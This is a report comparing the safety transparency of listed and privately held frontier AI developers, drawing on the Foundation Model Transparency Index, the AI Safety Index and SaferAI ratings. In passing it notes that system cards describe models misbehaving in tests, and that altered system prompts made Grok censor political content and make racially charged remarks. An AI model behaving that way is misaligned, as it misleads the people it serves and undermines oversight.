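# Safety transparency of listed and privately held frontier AI developers

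## The six companies, their listing status and the documents compared

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. It knows a lot about its models that outsiders don't, such as what data they were trained on and how much they would help someone build a weapon. Safety transparency is the extent to which outsiders can learn these things. The laws that require developers to disclose some of this information are only a year or two old, so most of what is public was published voluntarily, and developers differ widely in what they have chosen to publish.

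This report compares six American developers. Google, Meta and Microsoft are long-standing listed companies, so their shares trade on a stock exchange and they must file regular public reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew as private companies, whose shares do not trade on an exchange. Private companies can be as large as listed ones. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in April 2026 that its valuation would place it among the 15 biggest companies in the S&P 500, according to Fortune (2026). In November, Deutscher (2026) put its reported valuation at $1.25 trillion.

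Being listed could lead a developer to disclose more about safety or less. A listed company already has a legal duty to report to the public, and lawyers and accountants who do so every quarter. But bad news can bring down its share price, and shareholders may sue when that happens. Comparing listed and private developers became harder in 2026, when xAI and Anthropic both reached the stock market within about five months of each other.

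### Transparency is not safety

Transparency concerns what outsiders can learn about a developer, not how dangerous its models and practices are. A company can therefore do well on transparency and badly on safety, or the reverse, and Anthropic is a plausible example of the first case. It publishes reports on its new models that run to well over a hundred pages and describe those models misbehaving in tests. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the day before its shares began trading.

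Openness can make a developer look worse than a rival that published nothing, because critics work with whatever evidence they can get. Conversely, a company whose models are too weak to help anyone do serious harm could publish nothing without endangering anyone. A low disclosure score therefore means that outsiders lack information. It does not show whether the models are dangerous, though the missing information would often have helped to settle that question.

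### The developers and their owners

Google DeepMind develops Google's frontier models, the Gemini family. Google bought DeepMind, then a London research laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. Google DeepMind is not listed separately, so investors can buy into it only through Alphabet, Google's parent company, which also owns a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business.

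Meta's current AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, is also part of a larger company, which earns nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta set up the division in 2025. It had become known in AI for its Llama models, which it released with open weights, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run the model. This is a real form of openness, but someone who downloads the weights may still not know what data Meta trained the model on or what its safety tests found.

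Microsoft trains its own models, including the small Phi models and the MAI series, and is a major shareholder in OpenAI. It held roughly 27% when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, though later funding rounds will have changed that figure. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service and its Copilot products. A safety document about a GPT model is OpenAI's disclosure, even when customers use the model under a Microsoft brand, so anyone scoring Microsoft has to decide which models to count.

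OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Like Anthropic, the maker of Claude, it is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and suggests that the obligation might lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic remained a public benefit corporation when it listed, so it is now a listed company like Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft but has a different legal purpose.

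Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in March 2023. It began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024. It combined with the social network X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX renamed the business SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. Most of the evidence about its disclosures predates both names and refers to xAI.

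Some of these companies have financial ties to one another that a two-column comparison doesn't show. Alphabet and Microsoft were among the buyers when Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately alongside its public offering, as Constantin noted. Alphabet also owns about 7% of SpaceX's Class A shares, and both Google and Anthropic rent computing capacity from SpaceX. If one of the six changes what it publishes, some of the others have a financial interest in the result and can observe it closely.

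Founders control shareholder votes at SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, although all three companies are listed. Outside shareholders who want more disclosure about AI safety can ask for it or sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of share, one with one vote per share and the other with ten, and warns that Musk will be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes. He held about 82% of the votes after the offering. SpaceX also intends to use the exemptions from certain governance rules that Nasdaq allows to a "controlled company". The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold voting majorities through similar arrangements.

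### Who was listed, and when

| Developer | Owner | Private | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | At no point since Google bought it | Throughout; Google listed in August 2004 |
| Meta's AI division | Meta | At no point | Throughout; Meta, then Facebook, listed in May 2012 |
| Microsoft | Its own shareholders | At no point since it began training AI models | Throughout; Microsoft listed in March 1986 |
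| xAI | SpaceX since 2 February 2026 | Until 11 June 2026 | From 12 June 2026, as part of SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Its own shareholders | Until 18 November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, Microsoft and other investors | Throughout | Not listed by early December 2026 |

xAI became part of a listed company on 12 June 2026, when shares in its parent, SpaceX, began trading. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that SpaceX announced the merger on 2 February in a statement signed by Musk, and that xAI was valued at $250 billion within the combined company. SpaceX was still private then and did not publicly file its registration statement until 20 May, so xAI remained privately held, as a SpaceX subsidiary, for a little over four months after the merger was announced. Evidence about xAI from the spring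 of 2026 therefore counts as evidence about a private company.

Anthropic took longer to list. It announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets (Anthropic, 2026). It sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they opened at $111.50 the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

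OpenAI, the only private company among the six, also began the process of listing but has postponed it. It disclosed its confidential filing in early June, saying it expected the news to leak (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Starts IPO Process With Confidential SEC Filing*, 2026). On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the safety work ahead (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). By 1 December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

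### Status at measurement

Nearly all published measurements of xAI's and Anthropic's openness cover the time when they were privately held. Developers have published safety documents with their major models since about 2023, but by early December 2026 SpaceX had traded for just under six months and Anthropic for a little over two weeks. Assessments also take time to appear. Researchers choose a cut-off date, read what a developer has published by then, may send it questions, and publish their results weeks or months later.

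A clear comparison needs each developer's status at measurement, meaning whether it was listed or private when researchers collected the evidence behind its score. If an index published in December 2026 uses documents gathered in October, its score for Anthropic is for a private company, even though Anthropic's shares were trading by publication. Its score for xAI is for a listed company.

One weakness of classifying companies by their listing status on the scoring date is that a newly listed company's documents may mostly predate its listing. If someone had scored Anthropic's website on 20 November 2026, the score would have counted as a listed company's, but almost every page would have dated from before the listing. The result would have shown little about the effect of listing. A fair test requires documents that the company wrote after its shares began trading.

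Companies also start to change before they list. In April 2026, Friar said OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", according to Fortune. She was talking about accounting, particularly measuring revenue as the SEC would require. If preparing to list also affects what a company publishes about safety, some of the effect of listing would appear while the company still counted as private, and a comparison by status would understate it.

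### The documents

Four kinds of document come up again and again. Developers write two of them for anyone interested in AI and two for investors.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies, including Google, call it a model card. A full card covers dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It may also include findings from external evaluators, organisations outside the company that tested the model or reviewed the developer's claims. System cards have no standard form. They range from a few pages to a few hundred, and the developer decides which results to include.

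A safety framework applies to all of a developer's models. It sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what the developer will do if a model has them, such as adding safeguards or holding back a release. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. A reader would look in a model's system card to see whether the developer kept its commitments for that model.

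An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. It describes the business, its finances, its owners and the risks of investing. The risk factors in SpaceX's S-1 take up nearly forty pages. The SEC reviews the document but does not vouch for it, and SpaceX had to state on the cover that the regulator had not "passed on the adequacy or accuracy of this prospectus". A company may first submit a draft confidentially, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and get the SEC's comments before the public sees anything. OpenAI's draft is still confidential.

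A 10-K is the annual report that a listed company files with the SEC. It contains audited accounts, an updated list of risks, descriptions of significant lawsuits and management's explanation of the results. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have filed 10-Ks for as long as they have been training frontier models. SpaceX's financial year ends in December, so it will not file its first 10-K until 2027, and Anthropic has only just become required to file one. For both companies, the S-1 is the main securities document so far.

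The S-1 and the 10-K serve people deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. Their concerns only partly overlap with those of someone worried about a dangerous model. A test showing that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen would be central to a system card, but it might never appear in a 10-K unless the company thought it could lead to a lawsuit, a ban or another loss large enough to matter to the business.

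The reports of listed parents are also difficult to use because they cover the whole group. None of the three long-listed companies presented AI development as a separate business segment in its annual report for 2025. Alphabet divided its results into Google Services, Google Cloud and a collection of smaller ventures, and included the cost of developing its general AI models in group-level expenses. Meta had one segment for its apps and another for virtual-reality hardware and related products. Microsoft had three segments, none of them devoted to AI. These reports show how much each group spent on data centres but contain very little about any one model.

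SpaceX (2026), by contrast, reports AI as one of three segments, alongside Space and Connectivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the former xAI business brought in $2.56 billion of the group's $7.8 billion in revenue, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). The AI segment accounted for about 86% of capital expenditure, or $15.83 billion of $18.37 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Investors in SpaceX therefore have good reason to read about AI. But the segment includes the social network X and a data-centre rental business as well as Grok, and a full account of its revenue and spending could omit Grok's safety tests.

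Anthropic does little except build and sell AI models, and Constantin called it the first big "pure-play AI stock". Its annual reports, once published, will therefore focus on its AI business rather than cover it as one part of a larger group.

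## How the two main indices score the companies

Two groups regularly compare what the six companies publish, and each decides which facts to count and how much weight to give each one. A Stanford-led team of researchers produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades developers' safety practices.

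The latest FMTI came out in December 2025 and the latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Both use evidence from before xAI and Anthropic reached the stock market, so their scores for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are for private companies. Google and Meta are the listed companies in the comparison. Neither edition scores Microsoft.

### From disclosures to a score out of 100

A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve many purposes, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its 100 questions, or indicators, into three domains. The first 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The last 36 cover its use, including who the customers are, what the company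 forbids them to do, how it reports incidents and whether it protects whistleblowers.

Every indicator is worth one point, so disclosing the amount of water used in training counts as much as disclosing the results of risk tests.

The team contacted 23 companies in late April 2025 and asked each to write a report on its flagship model, answering every indicator. Seven agreed and had four weeks, or up to six if they asked for an extension. The team compiled the reports for six other companies itself, using websites, model cards, research papers and similar sources. It also ran an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude to look for anything the human searchers had missed.

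Two team members then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to send a first reply, which often led to meetings and long email exchanges. Companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points from the draft to the final version. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the time a company was willing to spend on the process affected its result.

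One indicator measures whether the developer runs a public bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding and reporting flaws, that covers the model. OpenAI described its scheme in detail and got the point. Anthropic also has a scheme but did not disclose some of the key terms, so it got nothing. There are no half points, and a zero can mean either that a company does nothing or that it says too little about what it does. The only other indicator on which OpenAI scored and Anthropic did not was about how long a company keeps users' data and how it deletes them.

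A company that rents its computers can still earn the point for energy use if it doesn't know how much it used, provided it says so and names the supplier that does know. A few indicators depend on what a company does rather than what it discloses. Only a developer that releases its model's weights can earn the point for open weights, so Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could not have scored 100 for the models in question, however much they disclosed about them.

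### The 2025 scores

| Company | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | The company |
| Writer | 72 | The company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | The company |
| Anthropic | 46 | The FMTI team |
| Google | 41 | The company |
| Amazon | 39 | The company |
| OpenAI | 35 | The company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | The FMTI team |
| Meta | 31 | The company |
| Alibaba | 26 | The FMTI team |
| Mistral | 18 | The FMTI team |
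| Midjourney | 14 | The FMTI team |
| xAI | 14 | The FMTI team |

The published mean score is 40.69. One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, apparently from an earlier draft, but only the scores in the table average to 40.69.

None of the top three companies trains models at the frontier, and all three sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers push for disclosure because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. The large developers score in the middle, with 15 points between Anthropic and Meta. According to the paper, this is because big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from an excellent one. Among the frontier developers, xAI is the exception, tied for last place.

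Companies with similar totals can disclose quite different things. OpenAI and Meta finished four points apart but had the same result on only 66 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85. Google matched Amazon on 82, OpenAI on 78 and Anthropic on 77, but Meta on just 68. Google, Amazon and Meta are all listed, so on this evidence listed companies don't share a common pattern of disclosure. (Low scorers match easily, because they share so many zeros. xAI and Midjourney agreed on 88.)

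### Three editions, three different measurements

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mean of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The method changed each time, so the rise and fall in this table's scores, including Meta's drop from first of the four to last, may not reflect changes in openness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless states that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

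The indicators stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, but the method of collecting evidence changed. In 2023 the team searched for public information, while in 2024 it asked companies to write reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the increase in scores.

The indicators changed between 2024 and 2025. Of the 100 in the latest edition, 55 are new, 36 are altered, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine are the same. The team also made some of them harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for in the later stages of development. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

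Even so, some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found cases where companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how the company detected and punished breaches of its usage rules, while the card for o3, the model scored in 2025, had very little on the subject. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. It is unclear from these examples how many of Meta's 29 lost points reflect a change at Meta and how many reflect the new questions.

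IBM and Writer raised their scores under the same new rules, by 31 and 16 points. Stanford University (2025) concluded from the spread of results that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. This leaves open whether being listed affects transparency, because listing is an incentive that applies only to some companies.

### Who took part

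For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports, and the index team compiled the ones on Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft, which the team had scored in 2024, declined to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the index.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six others averaged 25. One reason for the gap is that a company can reveal things in its own report that no outsider could find. Another is that secretive companies are less likely to volunteer. The paper offers a rough check on the second reason. Six indicators depend on something that has to be public anyway, such as a change log or terms of use, so a company gains nothing on them by writing its own report. On these, the companies that wrote their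 own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The volunteers seem to have been somewhat more open to begin with, but this gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores.

The resulting bias disadvantages Anthropic and xAI, both private at the time, and favours Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI was also private, so the bias doesn't affect all the private companies alike.

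Not writing its own report probably had only a modest effect on Anthropic's score. Its staff discussed the draft scores at length with the team. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary, so writing its own report would hardly have earned it those points. It still scored higher than Google, OpenAI and Meta, and correcting for the disadvantage would only widen its lead.

xAI's score is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and DeepSeek as the companies that engaged with the draft without having written a report, and xAI is not mentioned. Had it replied and gained the average ten points or so, it would have reached about 24, still below Meta. A full report of its own might have added more. The score of 14 is a fair measure of what the team could find in public, and a poor guide to what xAI would have disclosed if it had cooperated.

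Microsoft's absence is a different problem, because it leaves a listed company without a score. The team compiled reports on absent companies that it thought especially important, but not on Microsoft. Of the companies that declined, one said it was not an AI developer, another that this sort of transparency didn't suit a business-focused company, and a third that its staff were too busy. The paper does not attribute these reasons to named companies. If companies tend to decline when they expect a bad score, then Google's and Meta's scores make listed frontier developers look more open than they are, but the 2025 results cannot confirm this.

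The Stanford centre that hosts the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, which the team says was after it had finalised the scores. The paper discloses both facts. It also groups xAI with the "publicly traded" firms when it compares established companies with start-ups, although xAI was private throughout 2025. Using the FMTI to compare listed and private developers therefore requires moving xAI to the private group first.

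Stanford had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, so the 2025 scores are still the latest. They cover models that the companies or the Stanford team chose in spring 2025.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement, unlike the FMTI, which uses counting. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

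The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies. They gave grading sheets with this evidence to seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Each expert graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew well. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

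| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D |

The winter scores come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The letter grades make some changes look larger than they are. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, because the boundary between the two grades is 2.3. The report lists the new grade as C in its table but C+ in its text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the C.

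xAI's fall is much larger, and several things changed at once. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey, so the experts had less to go on. The institute also added two indicators on current harms, one about serious incidents and one about military use, and xAI failed that domain. The experts cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors. Going public was not among the causes, since the institute stopped collecting evidence nine days before SpaceX's shares began trading.

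Microsoft is missing here as well. The institute chose companies largely by their models' April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, and by their continued investment in frontier systems. It also made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia.

### What the information-sharing grade measures

Of the six domains, information sharing is the closest to transparency as such. The grading sheets record, among other things, the following:

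| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Published for the Claude apps | Not published | Not published | Not published | Published |
| Specification of intended behaviour | Published | Published | None | Promised | None |
| Report to the G7's Hiroshima process | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed one chapter |
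| The institute's survey | Returned | Returned | Returned | Returned | Not returned |

A system prompt is the instructions that a company gives its model before a user types anything. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in 2025, after two unauthorised changes to them. One change led Grok to censor political content, and the other led it to make racially charged remarks. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, though the programmer Simon Willison found that they leave out the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

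A behaviour specification explains how a company wants its model to act, particularly when instructions conflict. OpenAI's is about 28,000 words long. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. Meta has promised to publish one and to report how well its models follow it.

In the Hiroshima process, developers voluntarily answer a standard questionnaire about safety and governance. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers in full, so this is one of the few places where readers can compare companies' replies to the same questions. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part, but Meta and xAI have not.

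On these items, Google DeepMind looks more like OpenAI than like Meta, and xAI has published something that neither Google DeepMind nor Meta has. The companies divide mainly into three that join most voluntary schemes and two that don't, and each group includes both listed and private companies.

The grade is still an imperfect measure of disclosure. Signing the EU code shows a willingness to comply with the AI Act in a certain way, but it doesn't in itself give the public any information about a model. Two other indicators cover a company's record on AI legislation and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could be completely open about its models and lose marks on both. Returning the institute's survey is also an indicator, so xAI may have lost marks twice by not returning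 it, once on that indicator and again wherever the survey would have supplied evidence.

Readers also can't trace a grade back to its causes, because the experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a B-, although only OpenAI publishes a behaviour specification. Google DeepMind may have done better on something else, or the experts may not have thought the document mattered much. With the FMTI, a reader who disagrees with a score can look up the indicator and dispute it.

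The institute acknowledges a more basic limitation of the overall score. Companies control most of the evidence, so it is difficult to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe its practices. The institute also has to assume that official reports are true. If two companies publish no results from dangerous-capability evaluations, one because it ran none and the other because its lawyers objected, both will do badly on risk assessment. A gap between two companies' overall scores could therefore come from a difference in safety or in transparency.

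### Other ratings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, including Microsoft's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. The scores are low by design because the criteria describe what a mature industry would do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51%.

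SaferAI's scores measure what companies promise, because Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and did not check whether the company kept to it. That may explain why xAI is only four points behind Google DeepMind here, while the AI Safety Index, which also covers conduct, puts them far apart. The scores are also dated. Anthropic's applies to a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute.

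Among the five companies covered by the FMTI, the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study, Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in all three, but the order of the other three companies varies. Google scores higher than OpenAI in the FMTI, mainly because of indicators on data, access and release, although OpenAI does better on risks and safeguards. OpenAI is ahead of Google in the AI Safety Index, which gives safety more weight.

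Meta's position varies the most. SaferAI places it a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework has firmer commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's are often qualified by phrases such as "if deemed necessary". But Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that was last updated in September 2025, considers a company's research and model cards as well as its framework. Meta apparently does better on its commitments than on what it has published about its models.

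These ratings share material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and used AI Lab Watch's records of companies' safety research. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could appear in both its own rating and the Institute's. The FMTI team worked separately, so its finding that Anthropic leads the large developers and xAI trails them is more useful confirmation.

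A simpler test is whether a company has published a safety framework, as companies from several countries pledged to do at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not, including the French company Mistral. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all on METR's list, so the listed and private companies do not differ on this test.

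## What the companies disclose about training data, computing power and model design

Frontier developers disclose less about how they build their models than about almost anything else. On the 34 questions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) about what goes into a model, companies averaged 9.2 points in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three, according to Wan and colleagues.

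This information matters for safety. Training data can show whether a model was trained on material about dangerous subjects or on questions from the tests meant to measure it. No company in the index discloses how much its training data overlaps with those tests. Computing power roughly indicates how capable a model is likely to be, and EU law uses it to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

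### The 2025 scores

| Company and model | Status when scored | Data acquisition (12 questions) | Data properties (5) | Compute (9) | Model information (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Listed | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Listed | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Private | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI, o3 | Private | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Private | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

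The two listed companies, Google and Meta, scored slightly higher than the private companies on data acquisition, which covers where a company got its data. Google and Meta each earned four points, and Anthropic earned three. Data properties include the amount of data and the mix of languages and subjects. Meta was the only one of the five companies to earn any points in this category, because it disclosed how much data it had used.

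The compute scores depend largely on whether a company disclosed who provided the computers for training. Google, Meta and xAI said they used their own, and this earned Google and xAI their only compute point. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have relied heavily on other companies' data centres, did not disclose enough to get the point. The question therefore separates companies that own their data centres, including xAI while it was still private, from companies that rent them.

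Wan and colleagues left this question out when they compared established companies with start-ups on compute. The established companies disclosed 18.8% of the remaining items and the start-ups 21.4%. Moving xAI to the private group, where it belonged in 2025, reverses the order, to 22.5% for listed companies and 18.8% for private ones. The gap is weak evidence of a difference between the groups because its direction depends on how one company is classified. IBM also earned eight of the listed group's nine points, and Writer earned eight of the private group's twelve.

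### Data sources and customers' data

OpenAI's system cards have become less specific about training data. *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025, says GPT-5.2's training data came from the public internet, outside partners, and users, human trainers and researchers. *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, mentions only "diverse datasets" that the company filtered, partly to reduce personal information. It gives no sources, quantities or model size, although it covers safety tests at length.

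Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, is nearly as brief on the subject. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which AI models generated. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when they published these cards.

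Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists more categories, including downloadable public datasets, pages Google's crawlers collected, licensed data, user data, data from Google's own staff and synthetic data. xAI's August 2025 card for Grok 4 has a similar but shorter list. None of these cards reveals how much data came from each category or names the main websites.

Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all disclosed that they train on some user data. Meta's card for Llama 4 lists public posts on Facebook and Instagram and conversations with its AI assistant. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists data from users who had agreed to its use. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Google, Meta and xAI did not explain whether or how data deleted at a user's request would also be removed from the training set. Anthropic did not make clear how a deletion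 request would affect models already in training. Of the five companies, only OpenAI received the point for its deletion policy in their scoring.

Microsoft has disclosed much more about its small Phi models. Its December 2024 technical report on Phi-4 gives the model's size (14 billion parameters), the amount of training data (about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words) and the mix of that data. Synthetic data made up 40%, and the rest included web pages, rewritten web pages, code and material such as books. No company in this comparison has published a similar breakdown for a current frontier model. But Phi-4 was far from the frontier, so Microsoft risked less by explaining how it was made.

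### Computing power and energy

An outsider can estimate how much computing went into a model from the type of chip, the number of chips and how long they ran. Microsoft disclosed all three for Phi-4, which it trained on 1,920 Nvidia H100 chips for 21 days, or just under a million chip-hours. Meta reported 7.38 million H100 hours for its Llama 4 models.

OpenAI has released part of the same information about a much larger model. It said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. That is more information than the FMTI team found for o3, but the total computing power used can't be calculated without the length of the training run. The number of chips is also good publicity for a company that is raising money, which may be why OpenAI announced it at the launch but left it out of the system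 card's section on training.

Meta was the only one of the five to disclose any environmental effect of training. It estimated that training Llama 4 caused emissions equivalent to 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide, based on the electricity grids where its data centres are. It also reported a "market-based" total of zero, because it buys enough renewable energy to match its consumption. Google published an estimate in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. The estimate does not cover training, and outsiders cannot use it to calculate the total electricity used to answer prompts, because Google does not disclose how many prompts of each kind Gemini handles.

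### Open weights and model design

Meta scored 75% for model information, largely because it released Llama 4 with open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and examine its architecture, so there is little point in keeping them secret. Meta earned points for disclosing the model's basic properties, its detailed design and the models it was derived from. Only IBM and Writer reported how much time and computing power their models need to complete a standard task; Meta did not.

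OpenAI, which was private throughout, shows the same pattern. In August 2025 it released two open-weight gpt-oss models and disclosed their sizes, 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Two days later it released GPT-5 without open weights and did not disclose its size. Whether a company releases a model's weights seems to affect disclosure of its size more than whether the company is listed.

Open weights reveal much less about a model's training data than about its design. Developers of open models in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) were on average more transparent than the rest, but Wan and colleagues found that the three most influential, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were relatively opaque. Meta, for example, released Llama 4 without a technical report.

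Meta then moved away from open weights for its main models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, through its own apps and a private preview for selected developers. It did not release the weights, so outsiders could not check the model's size and design as they could with Llama. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. It was a listed company throughout, so a change in listing status cannot explain the shift.

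### Why developers stay silent

Copyright is the most obvious reason for developers not to disclose their training data. Authors and publishers could use a detailed list of sources to check whether a company had copied their work, and as evidence in a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors over pirated books. That December, the journalist John Carreyrou and several other writers filed a single lawsuit making the same claims against listed developers (Google and Meta) and privately held ones (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI).

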